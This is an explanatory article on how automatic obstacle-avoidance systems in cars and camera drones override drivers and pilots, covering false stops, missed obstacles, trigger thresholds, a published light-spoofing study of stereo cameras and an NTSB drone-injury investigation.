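# When an automatic obstacle-avoidance system overrides the pilot or driver because of a false detection

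## How an obstacle-avoidance system takes control, and the two ways it can be wrong

An obstacle-avoidance system senses objects or terrain ahead of a vehicle and can brake, stop or steer the vehicle by itself. Camera drones, cars, trucks and some fighter aircraft have one. In road vehicles it is usually automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when its software computes that a collision is imminent. While the system acts, it overrides the pilot or driver, meaning that its command replaces or blocks theirs.

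Obstacle-avoidance systems exist because people often react late or not at all. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, cites a US insurance-industry study in which cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. But a false detection can make a car brake on an empty motorway, or hold a drone still in clear air while its pilot pushes the stick forward. The system can also miss a real obstacle and let the vehicle hit it. With given sensors, making one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common.

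### Sensing, deciding, acting

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) straight towards a wall 60 metres away. Its obstacle-avoidance system repeats the same steps many times a second. Sensors (a camera, a radar, a lidar that measures distance with laser light, or some mix) detect what lies ahead, and software turns their readings into a distance and a closing speed. The software then works out whether the object is in the car's path and how soon the two would meet. If the result crosses the trigger threshold, the level of evidence or urgency at which the system acts, the software applies the brakes. BSI's *Automatic emergency braking (AEB)* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, describes the same steps and adds that the brakes come on "even if the driver takes no action". On a drone, the flight controller can slow the aircraft, stop it or steer it round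 the object.

The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. The car in the example has 4 seconds at 60 metres, 2 at 30 metres, and 1 at 15 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the typical AEB trigger, as of 2018, between 1 and 2 seconds.

Suppose this car brakes 2 seconds before it would hit the wall, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the international rule for AEB in cars and light vans, sets this as the minimum braking demand. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 225 / 10, or 22.5 metres. The car stops 7.5 metres short of the wall, or 3 metres short if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage.

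At double the speed, the same 2-second threshold leaves 60 metres, but the car needs 90 to stop and hits the wall at about 62 km/h. A fixed time to collision therefore cannot suit every speed. *Vision Zero* gives the example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another doing 9.99. The gap closes by a centimetre a second, so a 2-second trigger does not act until only 2 centimetres remain. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring brake lag and maximum deceleration and for assuming constant speed, and proposes "time to brake" as a better trigger for driver warnings. Time to collision is still the usual measure, partly because it needs only two numbers.

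### How much authority the system has

The mildest arrangement is a warning, which leaves the braking to the driver. Under Regulation 152, a car approaching another too fast for AEB to prevent the crash must normally warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes. That leaves little time to react, and at 54 km/h the car travels 12 metres in those 0.8 seconds. Kusano and Gabler (2011), in *Method for Estimating Time to Collision at Braking*, examined the event recorders of cars that had run into a stopped vehicle. Drivers who braked started, on average, 1.1 to 1.4 seconds before impact, and 12 of 59 appeared not to have braked at all. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who braked in time, but the system is not meant for them.

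Some systems let the operator cancel the braking. Regulation 152 lets the driver override it at any time through "a conscious action", such as flooring the accelerator or steering, and the 2020 text also mentions the indicator. Drone pilots more often have a switch to turn obstacle avoidance off. *Understanding Obstacle Avoidance*, a help page from the drone-mapping company DroneDeploy, describes a setting that is on by default and that pilots should turn off only when they are certain the area is clear.

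A manual override can prevent a correct intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) summarises a Finnish analysis of 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with AEB. The analysis found that the driver's input had prevented AEB from activating in 8 of the crashes, and that AEB had begun to brake in only 2.

In the most extreme case, the operator cannot cancel the command in the time available. Designers sometimes intend this, but more often it follows from the physics, even if the manual describes a way to override the system. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared loses 32 km/h every second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to understand what is happening has lost nearly 50 km/h before reacting. At a UN working party in September 2025, the French delegate raised the problem of false braking and cited hundreds of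 reports to the national market-surveillance authority. The car makers' association replied, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), that pressing the accelerator suppresses unwanted braking. This is correct, but it assumes the driver will realise within a second or so that the car is wrong and that the remedy is to accelerate.

### False detections, nuisance activations and missed obstacles

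A false detection is a report of an obstacle that does not exist or is not in the vehicle's path. *Vision Zero* calls the first kind a "ghost" vehicle. DroneDeploy attributes false detections on drones to sunlight, fog, reflections, cloud shadows and dirty sensors. A false stop is any braking, hovering or refusal to move caused by a false detection.

A nuisance activation is an intervention the operator did not need, whether or not the object was real. False and nuisance activations overlap, but US aviation rules name them separately. The FAA (2022) requires designers of cockpit alerts to minimise the effects of both "false and nuisance alerts". The distinction matters because a better sensor removes false detections but does not stop a car from braking for a real vehicle its driver was about to steer round.

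Under the current text of Regulation 152, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces in a consultation draft, manufacturers must show, among other things, that their systems can handle a car slowing from 30 km/h for a tight bend with another car parked straight ahead, just beyond the guard rail. When the driver starts to turn, the time to collision is at most 1.6 seconds, and by the time the car's path clears the parked vehicle, it is at most 1.1 seconds. Both are within the range in which AEB normally brakes, though nobody is in danger. A system that relied on time to collision alone would brake hard at that bend, so the software also has to predict where the driver is going.

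Regulators have changed what they count as an unwanted reaction. In 2020 the rule required manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision". The newer wording is "where there is no risk of an imminent collision". Braking for a hazard the driver had overlooked could therefore fail the old test, which depended on what the driver perceived, but pass the new one, which depends on whether there is a risk of collision.

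A missed obstacle is a real one that the system fails to detect or act on in time. The CAA's *Avoiding Terrain and Obstacle Collisions* (2023), a leaflet from the UK aviation regulator, warns that twigs big enough to wreck a propeller may be too small for a drone's sensors to detect, and that some systems will stop for a pole but not for a large brick wall. In 14 of the Finnish crashes, the cars' systems could not detect oncoming vehicles. Under the UN rule, a car approaching a stationary one at 60 km/h may pass the test even if it brakes too late and hits it at 35 km/h.

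### When acting is worth it

Sensors return evidence, seldom certainty, so the software has to act on a probability. Call p the probability that the obstacle is real and in the way. Call C_false the cost of a false stop and C_miss the cost of a miss, in any unit that allows comparison. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds off, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

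p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives this threshold for collision alarms. It is a case of the general classification rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the system should brake even when it is 97% sure that the road is clear.

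The formula assumes that a correct intervention has no cost and that p is known. Where braking only makes a collision less severe, C_miss should therefore count just the harm that braking prevents. Motro and colleagues show that if the estimate of p is always within some margin of the truth, the extra expected cost per decision is at most that margin times the sum of the two costs. The worse a miss is, the more precisely the system needs to know p. With costs of 1 for a false stop and 50 for a miss, an error of one percentage point can add about half the cost of a false stop.

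The relative harm of a missed detection and a false stop varies greatly between machines. When a drone stops for a false detection in open air, it hovers, and its pilot loses some time and battery. If it fails to detect a branch and hits it, it may lose lift and fall on someone. If the missed detection is 500 times as harmful, the drone should stop whenever the probability of an obstacle is at least 0.2%.

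In dense traffic, a false stop can cause a collision because another car is close behind. *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, a report in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, describes a driver whose car braked on a clear motorway near Lyon and was hit by another car. If a false stop in dense traffic is a fifth as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. The ratios of 500 and 5 are invented, but the threshold clearly rises as false stops become more dangerous. The same car would warrant a much lower threshold on an empty road at night than in rush hour.

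Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that, to limit this harm, makers tuned the AEB systems of 2018 for an extremely low rate of false braking, accepted more missed vehicles, and confined the systems to low speeds, where a false stop is less dangerous. Mobileye proposed reducing C_false itself by braking earlier and building up the force gradually, so that a mistake would neither jolt the driver nor surprise the car behind. The threshold could then be lowered. Mobileye's estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes is a supplier's projection, not a measurement, but the reasoning holds because the harm from a false stop depends partly on how the system brakes.

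The way a system is scored can also affect how much each kind of error counts. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving contest. The first setting tried braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing had gone wrong. The team then tuned the rules. According to the paper, the contest rewards cautious braking because a car is not penalized for being hit from behind. Ignoring rear-end collisions would be a serious omission on a real road.

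*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It describes an emergency brake that backs up an automated car's main system. In simulated crossings, the brake gave a false command in 1.12% of harmless trials and missed 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided.

### Why most interventions can be false

Even if an obstacle-avoidance system is very rarely wrong on any single decision, most of its interventions can be false, because it makes many decisions and real emergencies are rare. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second for 10,000 hours, about 27 years of driving an hour a day. That makes 360 million decisions. If one in 100 million is a false trigger, the driver experiences about 3.6 false stops. If two real emergencies arise in the same period and the system catches both, 3.6 of its 5.6 interventions,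 or 64%, are false.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual product. For false stops to fall to a tenth of all interventions, the system could trigger falsely only once in about 1.6 billion decisions. At the original rate, a million cars each driven an hour a day would produce some 130,000 false stops a year, though most of their owners would go several years without one.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are rare, only a small share of alarms will be true, even from a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate. The simulated crossings in *Corridor-Based Monitoring* included 34,663 avoidable collisions and 71,497 harmless passes, and 97% of the brake commands in those two groups were justified. If only one crossing in a thousand were dangerous and the error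 rates stayed the same, the justified share would drop to about 6%.

Counting each decision separately is a simplification, because a reflection that causes one false detection will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Designers commonly require several consecutive detections before the brakes engage, which removes brief errors but not persistent ones. This also delays braking. At ten readings a second, the car in the first example travels 4.5 metres during three extra readings, and with the slow brakes it had only 3 metres to spare.

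Drivers learn about the system mostly from its false stops. Jones observes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce drivers' trust and make the necessary alerts less useful. The drafters of Regulation 152 worried that false braking would lead drivers to switch the system off. Under the 2020 text, switching it off takes at least two deliberate actions, is impossible above 10 km/h, and lasts only until the engine is next started. One woman in The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* switches the system off every time she uses her car, which leaves her without automatic braking for real obstacles.

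## Camera drones that stop for obstacles that are not there

A false stop is usually far less harmful to a camera drone than failing to detect a branch, so the drone's trigger threshold can be low, and it will sometimes stop when nothing is there.

Most camera drones that sense obstacles use stereo vision, which computes distance from the images of two small cameras mounted side by side. Lidar and radar measure distance more directly, but they add cost, weight and power demand to an aircraft that may weigh only 250 grams. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, put one forward-facing pair of cameras on the Mavic Pro and pairs at the front and rear of the Phantom 4 Professional, according to its developer guide *Flight Controller*. Some newer models have cameras facing in every direction.

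### How two cameras measure distance

A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the left and right images, while a distant one appears at almost the same position in both. The shift between the two positions, in pixels, is the disparity. If the cameras are a distance b apart and each has a focal length of f pixels, an object at depth z produces a disparity d, and similar triangles give d / f = b / z. Rearranged, this is

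z = f × b / d.

For example, with a focal length of 400 pixels and a spacing of 0.1 m, f × b is 40. A tree 5 m away has a disparity of 8 pixels, a tree 10 m away has 4, and a cloud has almost none.

To find the disparity, the software has to identify the same feature in both images. Suppose the drone faces an empty sky and the software matches a wisp of cloud in the left image with a different wisp in the right image, 8 pixels away. The formula gives 40 / 8, or 5 m, so the software reports an obstacle 5 m ahead to the flight controller. The disparity alone can't reveal the error, because a real tree at 5 m would produce the same value. If the drone brakes for anything within 6 m, a false match with a disparity of 7 pixels is enough to stop it. That is about 1% of the width of a 640-pixel-wide image.

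Repeating patterns are a common cause of wrong matches. In this example, a wall 20 m away has a disparity of 2 pixels, and if its tiles are 30 cm wide, each one covers 6 pixels. Software that matches a tile to the identical one on one side measures 8 pixels instead of 2 and puts the wall at 5 m. Matching it to the tile on the other side would give minus 4 pixels, which is impossible for a real object, so the software can reject that match. When a pattern repeats at intervals wider than the camera spacing, a mismatch of one repeat can therefore only make the wall seem closer.

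A knock can also move the cameras. If it turns one of them outward by slightly more than one degree, every disparity in this example grows by about 8 pixels, and an empty horizon appears to be 5 m away. Drones correct for such shifts by calibration, and a bad calibration produces false detections that persist from flight to flight. In *Mavic 4 Pro*, a thread on an owners' forum, one pilot described a drone that kept detecting false obstacles. DJI's support staff advised a low calibration flight among obstacles, which did not help. The pilot then flew the drone 2 to 3 m above an empty football field, and the problem went away. This is one owner's account, but it is consistent with the geometry.

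Even when the matches are correct, distance estimates become less precise for obstacles farther away. An error of one pixel shifts the estimate for an obstacle at 5 m to 4.4 or 5.7 m, and for one at 20 m to 13 or 40 m. Mounting the cameras further apart would help, but small drones have little room for it, so they sense obstacles reliably only at short range. This limits the speed from which they can stop. DJI's *Phantom 4 Series Disclaimer and Safety Guidelines* warn that the aircraft cannot stop itself at a safe distance from an obstacle when flying faster than 14 m/s, about 50 km/h.

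### What the drone does, and how the pilot can override it

DJI (2025) describes the current behaviour in the manual for its Matrice 4 series of surveying and inspection drones. The pilot chooses an obstacle-avoidance action in the control app. With "Brake", the aircraft stops and hovers. With "Avoid", it keeps responding to the sticks but plans its own path around the obstacle. If the light fades and some of the cameras become unusable, an aircraft set to "Avoid" brakes and hovers instead, and the pilot must let the stick return to the centre before flying on.

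The pilot keeps some control after the drone brakes. A DJI support employee told a customer on the company's forum that an older model, when very close to an obstacle, will climb but will not fly forward, left or right until the pilot has pulled the stick back. Pulling back is also the remedy for a false obstacle, but a pilot who sees only clear air has no obvious reason to do it.

A pilot can override a false detection on the Matrice 4 by moving the flight-mode switch to Sport, which turns off obstacle sensing. The aircraft then has no protection against real obstacles in any direction. It also flies faster, needs more room to stop and reacts more sharply to the sticks. The pilot can instead stay in Normal mode and disable obstacle sensing in the app. That setting applies only to manual flight, so the sensors stay active when the drone is returning home or landing by itself. The aircraft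 enters Attitude mode automatically when it has neither usable vision nor good satellite positioning. In that mode it cannot brake or hold its place, and it drifts with the wind.

Software that flies a drone may receive no signal that obstacle avoidance has overridden it. In *Detecting when Virtual Stick refuses to move due to Obstacle Avoidance*, a post on DJI's developer forum, a programmer reported that a Mavic 3E correctly braked near obstacles without changing any of the three status signals he monitored. The drone also braked before the obstacle came within the braking distance he was checking against. An app in that position can detect only that the drone is not moving as commanded.

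The DJI manual lists conditions in which the vision system cannot work properly, including surfaces of a single colour or without clear texture, repeating patterns, mirrors, water, glass, moving objects, and lighting that changes often and drastically. The system also fails near surfaces lit at below 0.5 lux or above 40,000 lux. Direct midday sun can reach about 100,000 lux, so a white wall on a summer day may be outside the range. DJI advises extra caution with the "Avoid" setting below 300 lux, roughly the light in an office, and above 10,000 lux.

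DJI does not separate the conditions that cause false detections from those that cause missed obstacles. Judging from the geometry, many can cause both. A blank wall has no detail for the software to match between camera images, so the software may miss the wall, or it may match two patches of image noise and detect an obstacle that is not there. Clear glass is more likely to be missed, because the cameras record whatever is behind it.

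DroneDeploy says more directly that false detections are known to occur "when there are no obstacles present". It adds that false warnings may interrupt Mavic 3 Enterprise flights because of how DJI's firmware and developer software behave. It recommends, among other things, flying 10 to 20 feet higher. It gives no figure for how often false detections happen.

Some newer drones add a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser light instead of matching two images. The forward-facing lidar on the DJI Mini 5 Pro works in light too dim for the cameras, but it also has false detections. DJI warns in its *FAQ* for the Mini 5 Pro that dirt and debris can cause them, and that the lidar does not function properly in bright light.

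A drone can also react wrongly to a real obstacle because it has misjudged its own movement. *Unexpected move post-launch* (2024), from the British confidential safety-reporting programme CHIRP, describes a DJI M30T taking off at dusk with a wall about 6 m behind it. The pilot had moved only the throttle, but the drone pitched forward 25 degrees, shot about 4 m ahead less than a metre above the ground, and then braked. The logs recorded a backward speed of 1 to 3 m/s in the seconds before take-off, when the drone was standing still. The operator suspects that the obstacle-avoidance system responded to this false reading by braking hard, which pushed the drone forward, away from the wall.

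The theory is plausible, but the drone may not have been reacting to the wall. A drone holding its position will also pitch forward to cancel an apparent backward drift. Either way, the pilot was standing 6 m to the side and could not have intervened in time. CHIRP recommends keeping at least 10 m, rather than 5 m, from people and obstacles at take-off, and notes that an aircraft set to "Avoid" may move away from someone standing too close.

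### The DoubleStar experiment

Reports from pilots rarely show what the cameras recorded. Controlled evidence comes from *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021), a computer-security paper presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. The researchers used bright light to create false obstacles for two stereo cameras sold to robot builders, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and for a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone.

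The light worked because stereo matching software looks for patches of similar shape and colour at plausible positions in the two images. Strong light leaves a patch of glare in each image, and reflections inside the lens can add a faint green spot. When the software paired glare in one image with glare that had a different origin in the other, it computed a distance to an object that did not exist. Two older matching methods and three neural networks made the same kind of error when the team gave them altered images, although one of the networks, AANet, seemed to smooth away the green spots in one test.

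The paper's main figures, 15 m at night and 8 m by day, are the greatest distances between the lights and the cameras at which the effect appeared. The false obstacles appeared between 0.5 and 16 m from the drone, the full range its system could report. The drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 m. With the lights 15 m away, the false obstacle appeared at 16 m, too far away to stop the drone. The greatest distance at which the lights produced a false obstacle closer than 6 m was 13 m, at night.

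Zhou and colleagues then tried it on a drone in flight. In the ordinary positioning mode, the Phantom displayed a warning, stopped and stayed where it was while the pilot pushed the stick forward. This worked by day and at night. In ActiveTrack, a mode in which the drone automatically follows a moving subject and steers around obstacles, the false obstacle made it drift off its path. They demonstrated drifting on a real aircraft only in that mode. In simulation, they also hid a real obstacle by creating a false reading far away.

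These results show that a stereo system can produce a false stop with a pilot at the controls, but not how often this happens by accident. The team repeated each test three times, with the drone flying at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground. The effect could fail when the drone flew fast or high, or when the ambient light exceeded 4,000 lux, the level on a dull overcast day. However, low sun and floodlights also produce glare and lens flare, and DroneDeploy lists sunlight among the causes of false detections.

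DJI's spokesman Adam Lisberg called the method "clever but limited" in *Can hackers seize control of your DJI drone with this trick?*, a report from DroneDJ, a news site for drone pilots. He said that it would need an unobstructed view of a nearby drone, careful control of the lights and a lot of luck, and that it could not truly take command of an aircraft. The short range and slow flight in the experiments support much of this. However, the researchers found that rough aiming was enough. The pilot also loses control when the aircraft is stopped and pushed off course, even if nobody else can fly it at will. DJI said that its engineers had received the findings, but it did not announce a fix.

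### How hard the problem is to fix

Qiben Yan, who led the work, told his university's news service, MSUToday (2022), that manufacturers could tune their software against the effect and that he didn't think it would "be very hard to do". The article describes lens hoods and software updates as straightforward countermeasures. It also says the team affected drones from "dozens of yards away", although the longest distance in the paper is about 16 yards.

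The paper is less optimistic about the same defences. A hood reduces flare from lights outside the camera's view but does not block light shining straight in. It also narrows the field of view, a drawback for a sensor that has to watch for obstacles. Polarising film removed glare from sunshine but not from the lights in the experiment. The team thought software might detect pixels saturated by strong light, but did not test this. Software that ignored every saturated patch could also miss a real obstacle, such as a sunlit white wall.

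Combining different kinds of sensor looks more promising, but the benefit depends heavily on how the system combines them. Suppose two sensors each report a false obstacle in 1% of clear scenes and miss 5% of real obstacles, and their errors are independent. If the drone brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it stops falsely in about 2% of clear scenes and misses 0.25% of obstacles. If it brakes only when both agree, it stops falsely in 0.01% of clear scenes but misses almost 10% of obstacles. A drone maker who worries more about missed obstacles than false stops will choose the first rule.

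The errors may not be independent either. The RealSense camera can combine its stereo images with an infrared pattern it projects onto the scene. When Zhou and colleagues switched this on, the false obstacle remained under every condition they tried, probably because their light also washed out the infrared pattern. They expected lidar to be harder to deceive but did not test it.

Guo and Tan (2025), in *Rolling in the Deep*, found that flicker too fast for the eye to see can also upset stereo depth. Most drone cameras record an image one row at a time, so flickering light leaves stripes across it. If the two cameras were perfectly aligned and synchronised, the stripes would fall in the same places in both images. Real pairs are slightly misaligned, and although software corrects the geometry afterwards, the stripes in the corrected images don't match.

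In simulations with this slight misalignment, a widely used neural network estimated the distance to parts of a surface as about 2 m, the shortest it could report, when the surface was 7 m away. With perfect alignment, the stripes instead made the network overestimate the distance to parts of the surface by tens of metres. The same kind of light can therefore cause a false stop or a missed obstacle, and the pilot cannot tell in advance which will happen.

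Guo and Tan call their results preliminary, and they did not fly a drone. They added a simulated surface to road photographs from cameras 54 cm apart, several times the spacing on a small drone. The study therefore does not show how a commercial drone would react to ordinary flickering lamps. The results suggest that replacing older matching methods with neural networks has not solved the problem, partly because the networks are trained mostly on clean, well-aligned pairs of images. A network trained on flickering and badly aligned images might do better.

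### When a hover is not safe

A hovering drone usually gives its pilot time to look around, back away and choose another route, unless the drone has to move soon. Neither the take-off at dusk nor the DoubleStar flights led to a reported injury.

Battery charge is the most common reason a false stop endangers the drone. The Matrice 4 prompts its pilot to return when it has only enough charge left to reach home, and starts back by itself if the pilot does not respond. A false stop on that flight uses charge that the drone needs to get home. A headwind makes this worse by slowing the return. A drone 1.5 km downwind of its pilot, flying at 15 m/s into a 10 m/s headwind, covers the ground at 5 m/s and needs five minutes to get back, compared with less than two in still air. If it has six minutes of battery left, it cannot get home after a false stop of more than a minute. When the charge falls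 to what it needs to descend, the Matrice 4 lands. The pilot can steer it sideways but cannot cancel the landing, so the drone is lost if it is over a lake.

A pilot who recognises the false stop can usually prevent this, but turning off obstacle sensing in the app has no effect during an automatic return. The pilot has to cancel the return and fly home manually. If the drone has lost its radio link, the pilot can do nothing. According to the DJI manual, a Matrice 4 that loses its signal in poor light retraces its route and will "brake and hover" if it meets an obstacle. If the obstacle were false and the link stayed down, the drone would hover until the battery forced it to land.

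A false detection can also make a drone climb instead of stopping. When a Matrice 4 returns home in poor light with a preset return altitude, it climbs if its forward lidar detects an obstacle and continues until the way is clear. If the detection is false and persistent, the drone would climb to its altitude limit and hover there, often in stronger wind.

A false detection could also keep a drone from getting out of an aircraft's way. The Matrice 4 can pick up the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast, and when it calculates a risk of collision, its app displays an instruction to descend or climb immediately. A false obstacle overhead could block the climb, and the landing sensors can interrupt a descent close to the ground. A helicopter flying at 60 m/s covers a kilometre in 17 seconds, which is enough time to switch to Sport mode only if the pilot realises at once why the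 drone is not responding.

The "Avoid" setting can also steer the drone around a false obstacle and into a real one that the cameras cannot detect, such as a power line or a thin branch. Stopping for a false obstacle is therefore safer near wires than going around it.

### What the rules require

When they were adopted, the main US and European rules for small drones did not require any test of obstacle sensing or limit false stops. Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, adopted in 2016, lets small drones fly without the airworthiness certificate that a crewed aircraft needs and makes the pilot responsible for checking that the drone is safe to fly. The EU's 2019 regulation sorts drones into classes with technical requirements for weight, speed, height, electronic identification and other matters, and requires that a competent pilot be able to control the drone safely. A drone that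 constantly refused commands might fail that last requirement, but the regulation has no specific test for it.

Carmakers, by contrast, must show under UN Regulation 152 that their emergency braking copes with situations such as the parked car beyond the bend. With drones, the pilot is responsible. DJI writes in its manual that the sensing system "cannot replace human control and judgment". In its FAQ, DJI says the Mini 5 Pro has a certificate from an independent assessor for C0, the EU's lightest class, but that certificate doesn't show how often the drone will stop for obstacles that are not there.

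## Drones that misread the surface below them

Drones also carry downward-facing sensors, mainly for holding position and landing. A pilot can fly away from a false obstacle ahead, but must eventually land. The flight software relies partly on the downward sensors to determine whether the drone may descend and whether it has landed. An error can keep the drone in the air when the pilot wants to land, or stop its motors in flight.

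### The demonstration flight at Blacksburg

On 14 August 2018, a pilot from Virginia Tech's Conservation Management Institute was showing a DJI Phantom 4 to six students at a biological station near Blacksburg, Virginia. The flight ended with one of the students in urgent care. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from the drone's log in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published a year later.

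The pilot took off from a plastic picnic table beside a pond, in a small area surrounded by trees. The students stood less than 10 feet (3 m) from him, and he had no assistant. When he brought the drone back, it would not touch down on the table. He then tried what he called the shutdown procedure, pulling both sticks back and inwards. On a Phantom 4 that has landed, this stops the motors at once. In the air, the same stick positions make the drone turn right, pitch backwards and bank left.

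He also tried Autoland, the automatic landing function, which uses the Phantom's downward optical sensors to scan the surface. A feature called Landing Protection stops the descent if the software does not find the surface suitable. The last 70 seconds of the log follow.

| Seconds before the log ends | Pilot's input | Drone's response |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Throttle partly back, then both sticks back and inwards | Pitched, turned and banked, then hovered when he let the sticks go |
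| 54 | Autoland on, then both sticks back and inwards | Hovered briefly, then pitched, turned and banked |
| 49 | Throttle up | Climbed, still in Autoland |
| 39 | Throttle released, then both sticks back and inwards | Descended, then pitched, turned and banked |
| 28 | Throttle fully back for less than half a second | Landing Protection activated |
| 22 | Throttle back for 1.2 seconds, but not fully | Landing Protection activated again |
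| 4 | Both sticks back and inwards | Pitched, turned and banked, and the propellers hit something |

The pilot told investigators that he did not feel comfortable asking a student to catch the drone by hand, so he decided to crash it. It hit the ground and moved sideways towards the students. One of them tried to jump clear, but the propellers cut both her lower legs, and she needed nine stitches. The drone carried on into some bushes.

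The pilot had some reason to trust his shutdown procedure. On a mapping flight earlier that day, the drone had missed its landing point and the institute's director had caught it by hand. The pilot reported that the procedure worked correctly that time. The NTSB did not connect the two events.

The Phantom's obstacle-avoidance system braked after each inward stick command. The NTSB attributed this to the drone being low and close to people and objects, so these detections were probably correct. But the system could not protect the students on every side, because this model has only forward and downward sensors and the pilot's command sent it backwards and to the left.

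### Why a plastic table can prevent a landing

The log shows that the software did not find a suitable landing surface. The NTSB thought the plastic table had probably created excessive reflections. Its investigators did not travel to the scene, so this is an inference, but it fits DJI's warnings about reflective and textureless surfaces.

Poor sensor data tends to make a drone miss obstacles ahead but refuse to land unnecessarily. In forward flight, the software keeps the drone moving unless its sensors detect an obstacle, whereas in an automatic landing it keeps the drone hovering unless they confirm a good surface. A lack of visual detail can therefore cause the drone to miss a blank wall or refuse to land on a blank table.

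The refusal at Blacksburg was unnecessary in that the drone had taken off from the same table a few minutes earlier, but it is less clear whether it was a mistake. A picnic table is a small target in a breeze, and a drone that catches the edge can tip over with its propellers turning. A cautious designer might want the software to refuse tables even if the sensors could measure them perfectly. The refusal itself did no damage, and the drone hovered, as it should when it cannot confirm the ground.

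### An override the pilot nearly used

The pilot could have switched out of Autoland and landed normally, or overridden the landing check by holding the left stick, the throttle, fully back for two seconds. According to the NTSB, the log never shows the stick fully back for more than half a second.

He twice came close to making the drone land regardless. At 28 seconds before the end he pulled the throttle all the way back but let go too soon, and six seconds later he held it longer but did not pull it all the way. The log contains no sign that he knew a longer pull would have a different effect. The time requirement is reasonable in itself, because pilots also pull the throttle back for an ordinary descent. The software needs some way to tell that from an instruction to land regardless, and a long, full pull is hard to make by accident.

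The pilot used a complicated command that neither landed the drone on the table nor stopped its motors. Pulling the left (throttle) stick straight back and holding it there would have done both, because holding the throttle back for three seconds also stops the Phantom's motors once it is on the ground.

The manual also gives an emergency command that stops the motors in flight, which is to pull the left stick back and to the right while pressing the Return to Home button. That would have dropped the drone from a low height with its propellers unpowered, which is close to what he wanted when he decided to crash. The command uses the same left stick position as his shutdown procedure and differs only in the button and the right stick.

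These commands are confusing, but they are meant to keep pilots from stopping the motors in flight by mistake. If the inward stick command worked everywhere, a pilot who accidentally moved both sticks inward at 100 m would lose the aircraft and might hit someone underneath. DJI therefore made that command work only after landing and required an additional button in the air. This safeguard worked against a pilot who did not know that the command depended on whether the drone had registered a landing.

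### What the NTSB's finding leaves open

The NTSB found no anomalies in the aircraft or its software and concluded that the drone had responded to the controls as expected. It determined that the probable cause was the pilot's incorrect control inputs "due to insufficient knowledge of the aircraft flight manual procedures". It listed two contributing factors: how close the students were, and the decision to hold the demonstration near them in a confined area without help.

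The manual described both the override and the emergency stop, and the pilot had over a minute in which he could have moved the students back. The NTSB noted that he should have warned them or gone somewhere clear before forcing the drone down. He held the federal certificate for small drones but had logged only 8 minutes in command of a Phantom 4, plus about two hours flying one as a hobby. The institute had checklists for its two other drone types but none for the Phantom 4. The university had written a safety course for its drone pilots but was not yet using it. Federal rules did not require training on a particular model, and he had no documented training on this one.

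However, the NTSB's findings do not mention the design of the landing check or its override. The pilot's error and the blocked landing were both necessary for the injury, because he would have had no reason to crash the drone if it had landed on the table. Better pilot training would have been enough in this case, but other pilots with 8 minutes on the type will have landings blocked in the same way, and the override is no help to anyone who does not know the two-second rule.

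Unlike a driver facing false braking, who knows how to press the accelerator but may have only a second to do it, the Blacksburg pilot had plenty of time but did not know how to override the check. More time would not have helped him much, since he had begun to repeat the same command. An on-screen message explaining why the drone would not land and how to override the check might have helped. The NTSB did not report whether the app displayed such a message.

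The argument against blaming the design is that pilots have to learn any override, and that a prompt inviting them to override a safety check will lead some of them to land on water or on a person's foot. This is a good reason to make the override deliberate, but a weaker reason to explain it only in the manual, because the pilots who most need it are the ones who have not read that page.

An override can also fail when the pilot knows how to use it. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13* (2025) includes a report from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) on a test drone built by Malloy Aeronautics. In April 2024, the drone climbed and veered left when its pilot switched on an automatic mode at an airfield in Berkshire. He tried to trigger the flight-termination system from his main controller, but the software ignored that command in automatic mode. The backup controller worked,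 and the drone came down on two empty parked aircraft. The cause was badly tuned thrust control, not a ground-sensing error. The manufacturer later changed the software so that the main controller's command would work in automatic mode.

CHIRP's advisory board thought the crew should first have switched the automatic mode off again. It advised, "If you switch something on and something unexpected happens, switch it off again". At Blacksburg, this would have meant leaving Autoland, which was one of the two ways to get the drone down.

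### The drone that sank into the Thames

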